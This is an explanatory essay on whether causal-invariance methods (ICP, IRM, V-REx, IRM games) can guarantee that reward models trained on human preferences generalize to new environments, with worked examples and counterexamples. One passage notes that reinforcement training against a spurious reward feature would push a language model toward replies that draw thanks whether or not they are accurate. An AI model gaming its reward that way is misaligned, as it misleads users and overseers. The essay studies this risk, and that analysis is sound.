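# Can invariance and causal-structure assumptions guarantee that learned human values generalize to new situations?

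## What is being promised, and why does ordinary learning theory not provide it?

A reward model takes a piece of text, usually a question and a reply, and returns a number meant to match how good people would find the reply. Developers fit reward models to human judgements and then use them in place of human raters, because training a language model takes far more scores than raters could supply. A model that scores outcomes instead of replies is usually called a learned value function. In both cases, developers rely on the scores being right for replies and situations that nobody has judged. Some researchers try to prove that they will be, using ideas from the statistics of cause and effect. Their central idea is that if people's judgements have the same causes everywhere, a model built on those causes should work everywhere.

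### From choices to scores

Raters seldom hand out numbers. They usually read two replies to the same prompt and pick one, since people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, point out. To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from the idea that each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ, a positive number, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r leaves a formula in which only the difference of the scores matters:

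P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives reply A a score of 2.0 and reply B a score of 0.8. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 0.77. If the rater picks A, the training penalty is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26. If the rater picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.23, or about 1.46, and the training step pushes the two scores towards each other more than three times as strongly as it would have pushed them apart if the rater had picked A. The developer adjusts the model to make the total penalty over all the comparisons small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

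Scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would give the same 0.77. Comparisons between replies to one prompt therefore don't set a zero point, so a high score doesn't measure how good a reply is in absolute terms. Zhao adds that the formula is a tractable way to get a score from noisy choices, not a claim that human values really are a single number.

### What the standard theorem covers

Statistical learning theory does offer a guarantee for a model fitted this way. In the standard framework, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set out for non-specialists, some unknown distribution P generates the examples, each independently of the others, and P stays fixed. The *risk* of a function is its expected error on a fresh draw from P. Its *training error* is its average error on the n examples in hand. If the developer chooses among m candidate functions, then

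P(some candidate's training error is off from its risk by ε or more) ≤ 2m · e^(−2nε²)

With a million candidates, 50,000 comparisons and a tolerance of two percentage points, the right-hand side is less than one in a hundred billion. So if the chosen model misorders 25% of the training pairs, it will almost certainly misorder between 23% and 27% of new pairs. Neural networks have infinitely many candidate settings, so the theory replaces m with a count of how many different ways the class of functions can label a sample. The resulting bounds can be very loose, but the logic is the same.

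This is a strong result, and it needs no assumption about the shape of P. But it assumes that the training examples come from P, and it defines risk under P too. If the deployed model receives examples from a different distribution Q, the theorem is still true, but it concerns risk under P rather than risk under Q, which is what matters in deployment.

For example, a reward model might score whole conversations on two features, how accurate the reply was and how warm the user's next message is. In the simplest case, each feature is yes or no, and in the training data every accurate reply drew a warm message and every inaccurate reply drew a cold one. Function f gives a point for accuracy, and function g gives a point for warmth.

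| Conversation | Occurs in training | Score from f | Score from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate reply, warm message | yes | 1 | 1 |
| inaccurate reply, cold message | yes | 0 | 0 |
| accurate reply, cold message | never | 1 | 0 |
| inaccurate reply, warm message | never | 0 | 1 |

The two functions have the same training error and the same error on any held-out test from the same source, and the theorem's guarantee is the same for both. Even ten times as many conversations from that source would not help distinguish them. But they give opposite scores on a platform whose users are curt or always say thank you.

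Zhao proves the general version. Suppose some set of inputs has probability zero in training and positive probability in deployment, and nothing constrains the right answers there. Then there are two problems with identical training data but opposite right answers on that set, so any method that learns from the training data alone must get at least one of them wrong. Pukdee and colleagues have a related result for preference data. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, fitting it to unlimited data recovers the true preference probabilities for essentially every comparison that the data distribution covers, but the result gives no assurance about other comparisons. The table lacks *overlap*, the condition that every relevant combination of features (and of features with types of rater) appears in the data.

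Reward models may still work on unfamiliar inputs. A training method favors some functions over others that fit the data equally well, and the one it favors may be f. Broad pretraining also makes fewer situations unfamiliar. But neither training error nor an ordinary held-out test can show which function the developer has got. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which evaluates reward models on preference data from several domains, makes the same distinction. A held-out test from the source domain shows whether a model has learned that domain's preferences, but only a test on another domain shows whether the learned signal stays useful when prompts, response styles and dataset quirks change. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on learned rewards for robots, warns that such rewards can take arbitrary or misleading values on states that the training data did not cover.

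Using a reward model to train a language model also shifts the inputs that the reward model must score. The further training goes, the less the language model's replies resemble the ones people rated. Zhao calls the resulting mismatch in prediction quality the reward-model generalization gap. If the developer has unknowingly ended up with g, training will favour replies that draw thanks, whether or not they are accurate, and so will produce the conversations in the bottom row of the table, which were missing from the data.

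### Environments and kinds of shift

A guarantee about new situations must specify which situations it covers. An *environment* is one setting in which people collect data, such as a platform, a period, a country or a group of raters, with its own distribution over inputs and judgements. A function has a separate risk in each environment, and its *worst-case risk* is the largest of these over a stated set of environments. The set normally includes environments that nobody has observed, and some that nobody ever will. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) even mentions environments with the Sun switched off. Zhao sensibly cautions that a set that allows arbitrary judgements makes the task impossible, while a set that is too narrow may leave out the shift that matters.

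Data from a new environment are *out-of-distribution* if they follow a different distribution from the training data. The distributions can differ in two ways. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but people judge each input as before, as when a chatbot starts to receive more medical questions. In *concept shift*, people judge the same input differently. For example, raters in one country might penalize a blunt answer that raters in another would reward.

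Covariate shift is harmless when the training data already cover the new inputs well enough to determine the judgements there, but it can cause errors otherwise. In the table above, g would fail even if people on both platforms valued only accuracy, so that only the mix of conversations changed.

### Causes and effects of a judgement

The table is silent on what produces what, and this is where causal assumptions come in. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. The direct causes of a variable are its *causal parents*. Arjovsky and colleagues open with a three-variable model that fits the running example once its variables have new names:

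accuracy ← noise with variance v

judgement ← accuracy + noise with variance v

warmth ← judgement + noise with variance 1

Whatever is on the right of an arrow produces what is on the left. Accuracy and warmth are now quantities rather than yes-or-no values, and the user records the judgement as a number, which makes the arithmetic easier than it would be with choices between pairs. The user reads the reply, judges it, and then writes a message whose tone reflects that judgement. Accuracy is the judgement's only parent, and warmth is an effect of the judgement.

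Developers do use signals like the second feature. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes chatbots whose training reward gave a weight of 0.10 to the sentiment of the user's response. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) proposes scoring a reply by how likely it makes particular follow-up messages. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on the follow-ups in about 14,000 real conversations and mostly improved their scores on standard tests. But the signal is noisy. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the content of such feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

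An *intervention* replaces one or more equations of the model and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the platform adds a button that sends a stock "thanks so much!" after every reply, warmth becomes constant regardless of what the user thought, but the equations for accuracy and judgement still hold. Each possible intervention yields an environment.

The kind of shift the button has caused depends on which features the model uses. For a model that uses only accuracy, nothing has shifted, because each level of accuracy is as common as before and people judge it the same way. For a model that uses both accuracy and warmth, the button has caused a concept shift, because a warm message used to indicate a high judgement and now indicates nothing about the judgement. Warmth is therefore a *spurious feature*, one whose statistical relation to the judgement changes between environments.

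Let v be 10. With enough data, *empirical risk minimization*, the ordinary method of minimizing average error on the pooled training data, will put a weight of 1/11 on accuracy and 10/11 on warmth. The table gives the mean squared error of that predictor, and of one that uses accuracy alone, before and after the button.

| Environment | Accuracy and warmth | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| as in training | 0.9 | 10 |
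| warmth fixed at 0 | 18.3 | 10 |
| warmth fixed at 10 | 100.9 | 10 |
| warmth fixed at 100 | 8,282.7 | 10 |

Ordinary training makes no mistake here by its own standard. The user writes the message after forming the judgement, so the message carries information about the user's opinion that the reply's accuracy does not, and using it cuts the error to less than a tenth in the training setting. But relying on the message also lets the error grow without limit once something interferes with warmth. The right-hand column does not change because judgement minus accuracy is just the noise in the judgement equation, which the button does not affect.

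### The promise

The guarantee is that if the judgement depends on its causes in the same way in every environment, and those causes can be found, then a predictor that uses only those causes has bounded error in new environments, including ones unlike any in the training data.

Arjovsky and colleagues define "in the same way" for their setting. An intervention may change the other variables in any way, so long as no variable ends up causing itself, the expected judgement given its causal parents stays the same, and the variance of the judgement around that expectation stays within a finite range. They state that the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over all environments produced by such interventions uses only the causal parents. In the running example, its worst-case risk equals the largest noise variance allowed.

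A bounded error can still be large. The accuracy-only predictor has eleven times the error in the home environment, so a developer who expects no interference with warmth might reasonably choose not to use it. The predictor also needs the rule by which the causes act, as well as a list of them. In the example the rule is a straight line, so data on middling replies are enough to determine the score of a superb one. If the rule were an unknown curve, the problem of f and g would return for accuracies missing from the training data. The promise also covers only the judgements people record, which may be a biased measure of what they value.

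The second equation in the example never changes, which means we have assumed that human judgement responds to the same causes in the same way across platforms, periods, countries and groups of people. Real raters may not respond this way, and we need evidence about people to find out whether they do.

A learner must also be able to find the causes. Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization, the two best-known methods, look for them by comparing several training environments. But features such as accuracy are not labelled in a conversation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a preference dataset holds only a small subset of the possible prompts and replies, often with a single user's verdict on each. They say that generalizing to new text therefore means assuming that a much smaller set of hidden features determines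 the reward. When two of those features always vary together in the data, as accuracy and warmth did in the first table, we cannot tell their effects apart.

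## How would invariance across environments produce a guarantee?

If the causes of a judgement act the same way everywhere, comparing environments should help reveal them, because rules built on other features tend to change between environments. A guarantee requires a procedure that finds the causes with a known chance of error, and a proof that a rule using those causes will hold in unsampled environments. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a procedure for finding the causes in the easy case, where every candidate feature has already been measured. In the running example, each conversation would come with one number for accuracy and another for warmth.

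### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of structural causal models. As long as nothing interferes with the judgement's own equation, the judgement has the same distribution given its causal parents in every environment, whatever happens to the other variables. A set of features that leaves out a parent or takes in an effect often lacks this property. ICP therefore works as follows:

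1. List every subset of the measured features, including the empty set.
2. For each subset, test whether one linear rule, with one distribution of errors, fits all the environments. Discard the subset if the test rejects this at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Return the features that belong to every surviving subset.

A fast version of the test fits a single regression to the pooled data, then checks whether the residuals in each environment have the same mean and variance as those in the other environments.

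Suppose that users on two platforms are equally erratic, so the noise in the judgement has variance 10 on both. Accuracy varies more on platform 2, where its variance is 20 instead of 10. Warmth is still the judgement plus noise of variance 1. With unlimited data, the four possible subsets give these results:

| Features used | Best weights, platform 1 | Best weights, platform 2 | Leftover variance, platforms 1 and 2 | Outcome |
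|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 20 and 30 | discard |
| accuracy | 1 | 1 | 10 and 10 | keep |
| warmth | 0.952 | 0.968 | 0.95 and 0.97 | discard |
| accuracy, warmth | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.091, 0.909 | 0.91 and 0.91 | keep |

The pair survives because nothing on these platforms has interfered with warmth. But accuracy is the only feature in both surviving subsets, so ICP returns accuracy alone. A third platform with the "thanks so much!" button would also eliminate the pair.

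The proof that this works in general takes only a few lines. The set of true causal parents is one of the subsets on the list, and it really is invariant, so the test wrongly discards it with probability at most α. If it survives, the output cannot include anything outside it, because the output contains only what all the survivors share. Hence

P(every feature in the output is a causal parent) ≥ 1 − α

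ICP may run thousands of tests, but the bound needs no correction for their number because only the test on the true parents has to be correct. The bound also holds no matter how similar the environments are.

ICP returns fewer variables when the environments are too similar. With a single environment, the empty set survives and ICP returns nothing. The same happens if two platforms differ only in how users express warmth, because the judgement then has the same distribution on both. Peters and colleagues observe that interventions on the effects of a variable can rule those effects out as causes but cannot identify the actual causes. Small samples also shorten the output. With a few hundred conversations per platform, the test would probably miss the slight difference in the warmth row of the table. The subset containing only warmth would then survive, and because it shares no variable with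 the subset containing only accuracy, the output would again be empty.

If ICP misses some causes, its output is a problem for prediction, even if everything in it is a genuine cause. Suppose the judgement depends on brevity as well as accuracy, and ICP finds only accuracy. If accurate replies tend to be short on one platform and long on another, the best rule based on accuracy alone will differ between the two. So the worst-case guarantee requires the full set of parents, and the 1 − α bound does not ensure that ICP finds them all.

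Peters and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, ICP finds all the parents in some linear models with normally distributed noise and no hidden variables. For instance, it is enough to have one environment for each feature that shifts only that feature. A single extra environment is also enough if it randomly rescales the noise in all the features at once. The developer doesn't need to know which features an environment changed, only that it didn't change the judgement's equation. The developer can even make environments by splitting one dataset, as long as the judgement doesn't influence the variable that defines the split. Conversations could be split by date, for example, but not by whether the user came back the next day, since satisfied users are more likely to return.

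The other limit is computing time, because thirty features have more than a billion subsets. The developer can assume that there are only a few parents and search only small subsets, or discard weak features first, which adds a second chance of error. Neither approach helps much with raw text, where nobody has listed the features.

### Why the causal rule is best in the worst case

According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), the economist Trygve Haavelmo was the first to formalize the fact that a model which predicts a variable from its direct causes stays valid under interventions on the other variables. To see why such a model is also the best in the worst case, take a rule that gives accuracy weight *a* and warmth weight *c*, and suppose an intervention can set either feature to any value *t*.

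If c is not zero, setting warmth to t adds c²t² to the expected squared error, which grows without limit as t increases. If c is zero but a is not 1, setting accuracy to t makes the error (1 − a)²t² plus the variance of the judgement noise, which also grows without limit. Only the rule with a = 1 and c = 0 avoids this, because its error equals the noise variance for every t. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) proves more generally that, in linear models, every set of weights other than the causal one has infinite worst-case error. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) also links the causal weights to the smallest worst-case risk, and suggests that researchers can therefore think about causality in terms of optimizing such a risk.

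Huge values of t make the proof easy, but the causal rule can be optimal without them if warmth carries no information about the judgement in at least one possible environment. An example is a platform where the button sends the same message every time. If the noise variance is 10, no rule can have an error below 10 on that platform. The causal rule, which uses only accuracy, has an error of 10 there and on every other platform with the same noise, so no rule can have a lower worst-case risk.

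In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a version of this that does not mention causes. If the judgement has the same distribution given some set of features in every environment, then predicting from those features minimizes the worst-case squared error over all distributions that preserve this relation. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) point out in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* that the proof also needs the set of environments to include, for each environment, a modified version in which the remaining features add nothing to the prediction. They generalize this condition to nonlinear models and call it controllability.

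Their example is a classifier that names the animal in a photograph. For every picture of a dog on grass, a photographer could reproduce the light and wind in a studio and shoot the same dog in front of a green screen, so that the background provides no information about the animal. If the set of environments includes such studios, a classifier that uses only the animal's appearance is optimal. But if every photograph the classifier will be given shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background is reliable information and ignoring it is a mistake. If the set includes total darkness, no useful feature is invariant and the problem has no reasonable solution. So whether invariance is the right goal depends on which environments the developer believes could occur.

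A relation may be stable only after an analyst mathematically cuts the changeable features off from their own causes. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) explains that in this case the required counterpart environments may not exist, and a rule that uses all the stable features may not be the best one.

The developer also has to assume that the invariance extends to the new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues separate two claims: that the judgement's relation to certain features is the same in all the training environments, and that it is also the same in the environment where the model will work. The developer can test the first claim from training data, but not the second. They believe that no useful result about unseen environments is possible without an assumption of the second kind. I think the most important point about the whole approach is that it extends a stability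 observed in a few environments to others by assuming that it exists there.

### What invariance costs

Arjovsky and colleagues compare ordinary training with an invariant rule, using their three-variable model with a second training environment added. Accuracy and the judgement noise both have variance 10 on one platform and 20 on the other, so replies on the second platform vary more in quality and its users are more erratic.

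A regression on accuracy alone gives it a weight of 1 on both platforms. A regression on both features gives weights of 0.091 for accuracy and 0.909 for warmth on the first platform, and 0.048 and 0.952 on the second. Empirical risk minimization on data pooled equally from both platforms gives 0.0625 and 0.9375. The table compares this pooled rule with the accuracy-only rule on the training platforms and after two changes to how users write.

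| Environment | Error of the pooled rule | Error of accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| variance 10, as in training | 0.92 | 10 |
| variance 20, as in training | 0.96 | 20 |
| variance 10, warmth fixed at zero | 18.8 | 10 |
| variance 10, warmth with its sign reversed | 73.6 | 10 |

The last row might describe a community where contented users leave without a word and dissatisfied ones write elaborately polite complaints.

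The invariant rule, which uses only accuracy, has eleven times the pooled rule's error on one training platform and twenty-one times on the other. Which rule has the lower average error overall depends on how often users' habits change. At variance 10, the invariant rule does better if more than about half of all conversations come from platforms where warmth is always zero. If the sign is reversed on those platforms instead, one conversation in eight is enough.

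Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which the strength of the link from the target to its effect varies at random between environments. If the average strength is zero, pooling always does worse on average than the invariant rule in new environments. If the average is not zero, as is presumably the case for the link between satisfaction and thanks, the invariant rule does better on average only if the strengths vary enough.

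Minimizing the error on the worst training platform instead of the average error does not help. The worst platform here is the one with variance 20, and the best rule for it puts even more weight on warmth, 0.952. Arjovsky and colleagues show that such robust training amounts to minimizing a reweighted average of the training errors, so it protects against mixtures of the training environments but not against a change in what warmth means.

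ICP does not select the accuracy-only rule either. That rule leaves errors with variance 10 on one platform and 20 on the other, so the test rejects it, along with every other subset of features. Yet the weight on accuracy is exactly 1 on both platforms, and it would be odd to reject the feature because some users are more erratic than others.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to allow for unequal noise and to work on raw inputs, where the useful features are not given in advance. IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final rule w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the risk in environment e, the objective is

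minimize the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

subject to w being the best possible rule on top of Φ in each of those environments separately.

The problem has two levels because each candidate Φ defines a regression problem in every environment, and Φ qualifies only if the same w solves all of them. In the running example, a representation that keeps only accuracy qualifies because the best weight is 1 on both platforms, and its total error is 30. A representation that keeps accuracy and warmth separate does not qualify, because the best weights differ between platforms. A representation that discards everything also qualifies, since the best constant prediction is zero on both platforms, but its total error is 60. The constraint therefore excludes warmth, and minimizing the total error ensures that accuracy is kept.

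For a neural network, solving a fresh set of regressions after every small change to Φ would be far too slow. The obvious shortcut is to penalize the distance between w and the best rule in each environment, but this misbehaves just where it matters. As Φ shrinks the warmth feature towards zero, the best rule compensates with an ever larger weight on it, so the distance jumps at the exact point where warmth disappears. Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how far w is from satisfying the condition for an optimum, which changes smoothly. They also noticed that a model could cheat by shrinking Φ and enlarging w, which leaves the predictions as they were but reduces the penalty. To prevent this, they make w a fixed multiplier of 1 and let Φ produce the whole prediction. The result is IRMv1:

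minimize over Φ the sum, over training environments, of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The first term is the ordinary training error. The slope in the second term measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the predictor is not optimal there. The constant λ sets how much more training error the developer will accept for a smaller slope, and at λ = 0 IRMv1 is ordinary training.

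For the pooled rule in the example, the slope is 0.59 on the first platform and −0.59 on the second. Slightly smaller predictions would work better on the first platform and slightly larger ones on the second, so the pooled rule is optimal on neither. For the accuracy-only rule, both slopes are zero. No linear rule that gives warmth a nonzero weight c can have zero slope on both platforms, because a single quantity computed from its weights would have to equal both c²/10 and c²/20. Two environments are therefore enough to rule out every linear rule that uses warmth in this example, whereas with one environment many such rules would have a slope of zero.

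In practice λ must be large, because giving up warmth increases prediction error so much. Even at λ = 10,000, the rule that minimizes IRMv1 in this example gives warmth a weight of about 0.11. Arjovsky and colleagues show that for linear w the solutions approach those of the original objective as λ grows without limit. They also acknowledge that some non-invariant predictors can have a penalty of zero.

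### Which changes, and how many environments?

IRM's guarantee covers only valid interventions, which leave the average judgement unchanged for each combination of causes and keep its variance within a finite range. ICP is stricter and requires the whole equation for the judgement, including the noise, to stay the same. Under IRM's condition, a platform with careless raters counts as a valid environment, provided their mistakes average out. A platform that tells its raters to mark down blunt replies is not valid if bluntness is one of the causes, because the same reply now gets a lower score on average. Finding out whether real differences between raters are more like the first case or the second requires evidence about people, because the mathematics doesn't settle it.

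Invariance across the training environments does not automatically mean invariance across all valid ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does in a linear setting, which they state as Theorem 9. The judgement is a weighted sum of some hidden causes plus independent noise. The model sees d numbers, each of which may be a linear mixture of the hidden causes and of other hidden variables, such as warmth, that may correlate with the noise. The representation Φ is also linear and keeps r independent combinations of the d numbers. If there are at least

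d − r + d/r

training environments, and they differ enough from one another, then a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all environments of this form.

With d = 10 and r = 5, the formula gives 10 − 5 + 2 = 7 environments. A representation that keeps only two combinations needs 10 − 2 + 5 = 13, so discarding more information increases the number required. (The paper's definition of "differ enough" requires strictly more environments than the formula gives, so 7 becomes 8.) Each environment must provide an equation that the others do not imply. Splitting a dataset at random into seven parts would not help, because all the parts have the same distribution.

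Reward models' internal representations contain thousands of numbers. At d = 4,000 and r = 2,000, the formula gives 2,002 environments, and the theorem assumes the averages in each are known exactly, which would require unlimited data from each. Few developers have anything close to that many environments with that much data from each.

Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic, and their simulations support that view. They generated data with ten causal and ten non-causal features, so d = 20 and r = 10. The formula gives 12 environments for these values, but they trained on only three, with 1,000 samples from each. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training or ICP in all eight variants of the simulation, including those with hidden common causes. ICP tended to reject most features, so it made small errors on the non-causal weights and large ones on the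 causal weights. However, the simulated data were linear, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a comparable theorem for nonlinear representations, the kind that neural networks learn.

### Colored MNIST

Their best-known experiment tests IRM on a neural network. MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a problem with the same structure as the running example, in which the shape of the digit plays the part of accuracy and color plays the part of warmth. They built each example in three steps:

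1. Give the image a provisional label of 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Copy the final label into a color code, flip the code with some probability that depends on the environment, and color the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The probability in step 3 is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. A model that uses only color is therefore right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. A model that recognizes every digit and ignores color is right 75% of the time in all three, because of the flips in step 2. Color predicts the label better in training, and the difference between 80% and 90% is the only sign in the training data that it is unreliable.

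The results are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations:

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

Ordinary training does much worse than guessing in the test environment, while IRM comes within about six points of a model that never sees color. IRM's training accuracy, however, is nearly 17 points lower than that of ordinary training. IRM learned from only two environments and extrapolated to a test environment far outside the range between them. It did not remove the influence of color entirely. For its most confident predictions, the frequency of each label still differed somewhat between environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues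 suspect is due to the small number of such examples.

The experiment's design favors IRM. The stable feature is stable by construction, the unstable one differs between the training environments, and the data are already sorted by environment. The experiment shows that a neural network can learn to prefer a weaker but stable feature under these conditions. Preference data may not meet them, and a rerun by other researchers, described below, found much more variation between runs.

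### Two other objectives

*Risk extrapolation* replaces IRM's slope penalty with something simpler. If a model relies on color, its error will differ between the two training environments, so one can discourage this by penalizing the difference. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes the objective V-REx:

minimize the sum of the training risks + β · (variance of the training risks)

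With a large β, training favors similar errors across environments, even if the error in the model's best environment rises. On Colored MNIST, this pushes the model away from color, which is 80% and 90% accurate in the two training environments, and towards shape, which is 75% accurate in both. V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment, slightly above IRM's 66.9%, although according to the paper some results in its table came from tuning on the test set. V-REx beat IRM by a wider margin on versions of the task in which the mix of digits or colors also changed between environments.

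The paper also proves that equal risks can be enough to identify causes in a linear model. Suppose the environments include three interventions on each feature, each fixing it at a different value. For any rule other than the causal one, the risks are equal only if all three fixed values solve the same quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so no such rule can have equal risks under all three interventions.

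However, V-REx treats unequal noise as if it were a sign of a spurious feature. In the running example, the accuracy-only rule has risks of 10 and 20, and the pooled rule has risks of 0.92 and 0.96. The pooled rule's risks have both the smaller sum and the smaller variance, so it scores better under V-REx at every value of β. The paper reports the same weakness in its simulations and states that IRM has the advantage when some environments are inherently noisier. This matters for human judgements because some groups of raters will surely be less consistent than others.

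*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) pursues IRM's original goal by a different method. Each environment gets its own final rule, and the model predicts with the average of these rules. Training adjusts each environment's rule in turn to reduce the average's error on that environment's data. This game is at a *Nash equilibrium* when no environment's error can be reduced by changing only its own rule. Ahuja and colleagues prove that these equilibria are exactly IRM's invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed rules are also allowed.

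This is because changing one environment's rule, with the others fixed, can turn the average into any rule. At an equilibrium, no such change can improve the average's performance in that environment. The average must therefore already be the best rule for every environment, which is the constraint in IRM. The result covers both linear and nonlinear rules, but it concerns invariance across the training environments and does not extend the linear guarantee for unseen environments to neural networks.

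Taking turns does not always lead to an equilibrium. In one experiment on colored images of clothing, the model's training accuracy swung repeatedly between about 88%, when it relied heavily on color, and about 75%, when it hardly used color. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when accuracy was low, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. On Colored MNIST, the version of the game with a fixed representation reached 59.9% accuracy in the test environment, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over ten runs, and the version that also learned the representation reached 49.1%. In their own runs, IRM averaged 62.8%, but with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

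## When does the mathematical guarantee break down?

Arjovsky and colleagues' linear theorem gives a number of environments sufficient for its guarantee, but it leaves open what happens with fewer and does not cover neural networks. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyzed both cases using a simple model of the data. They found that in both, a predictor relying on spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint, or very nearly satisfy it, and still have a lower training error than the invariant predictor.

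### One environment too few

Their model starts with a label y, which is +1 or −1. In the running example, +1 could stand for a user who judges the reply good and −1 for a user who judges it bad. Given the label, the features are random draws:

invariant features ← normal, with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c²

spurious features ← normal, with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e²

The values μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e depend on the environment e. There are d_e spurious features, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call environmental features. The learner sees only an input x that mixes all the features without losing any information. It knows which environment each example came from and has unlimited data from each one, so small samples cannot be the cause if it fails.

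Here the label produces the features, whereas in the running example accuracy produces the judgement. This difference doesn't matter for the invariant features, because the data look the same either way. The target is the *optimal invariant predictor*, which applies the best rule to the invariant features and ignores the rest.

Theorem 5.1 covers the case where x is a linear mixture and the representation Φ is linear too. With E training environments:

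- If E is greater than d_e and the environments differ enough, every predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features, apart from useless constant ones. The optimal invariant predictor has the lowest risk among them.
- If E is d_e or less and no environment's mean is a weighted sum of the others, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has strictly lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor.

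With 20 spurious features, then, a developer needs 21 environments. With 20, a perfect solution of the IRM problem is the wrong predictor.

An example with two spurious features shows how this happens. Suppose accuracy has mean 1 among satisfied users and −1 among dissatisfied ones, with variance 1, on every platform. The spurious features are the warmth of the user's next message and the number of emoji in it, both measured relative to the average and with variance 1. Among satisfied users on platform 1, warmth has mean 2 and emoji count has mean 1. These two means are swapped on platform 2, where people prefer emoji to words. Among dissatisfied users, each mean has the opposite sign.

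Warmth alone would violate IRM's constraint, because its best weight is 4 on platform 1 and 2 on platform 2. But warmth plus emoji has mean 3 and variance 2 on both platforms, so the best weight on the sum is 3 on both. A representation that keeps accuracy and the sum therefore satisfies the constraint. The table gives the share of judgements that each of three rules predicts correctly when satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally common. The last column shows results for a platform of polite complainers, where the means of warmth and emoji among satisfied users are −2 and −1.

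| Features used | Platforms 1 and 2 | Polite complainers |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| warmth + emoji | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| accuracy, and warmth + emoji | 99.0% | 6.8% |

All three rules satisfy IRM's constraint on the training platforms, and IRM picks the one in the bottom row because it has the lowest training error. A third training platform would rule out the sum if it differed from the first two in a new way. If satisfied users there wrote warm messages with few emoji (means 2 and −1), the best weight on the sum would be 1 there instead of 3, and no other combination of warmth and emoji would have the same best weight on all three platforms.

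The general proof uses the same trick. Rosenfeld and colleagues look for a direction p in the space of spurious features such that

p·μ_e = σ_e² · μ̃ in every training environment,

where μ̃ is a single number. The best weight on the combined feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, which comes to 2μ̃ everywhere. Each environment adds one equation, and p has d_e coordinates to adjust, so a solution exists as long as there are no more equations than coordinates.

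The second row of the table illustrates their Theorem 5.3. With d_e environments or fewer, there is a predictor that satisfies the constraint using *only* spurious features. It makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where the combined spurious signal, σ_e·μ̃, exceeds the invariant signal, ‖μ_c‖/σ_c. (A further mild condition applies if one label is more common than the other.) In the example, the two signals are 2.12 and 1. In simulations with variance 1, the spurious signal closely tracked the square root of d_e − E, so with 100 spurious features and 10 invariant ones, the purely spurious predictor would typically make fewer errors until the developer had about 90 environments.

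V-REx, which penalizes differences in risk between environments, has the same weakness. Warmth plus emoji predicts equally well on both training platforms, so the variance of the risks is zero, and so is the penalty, however large its weight β.

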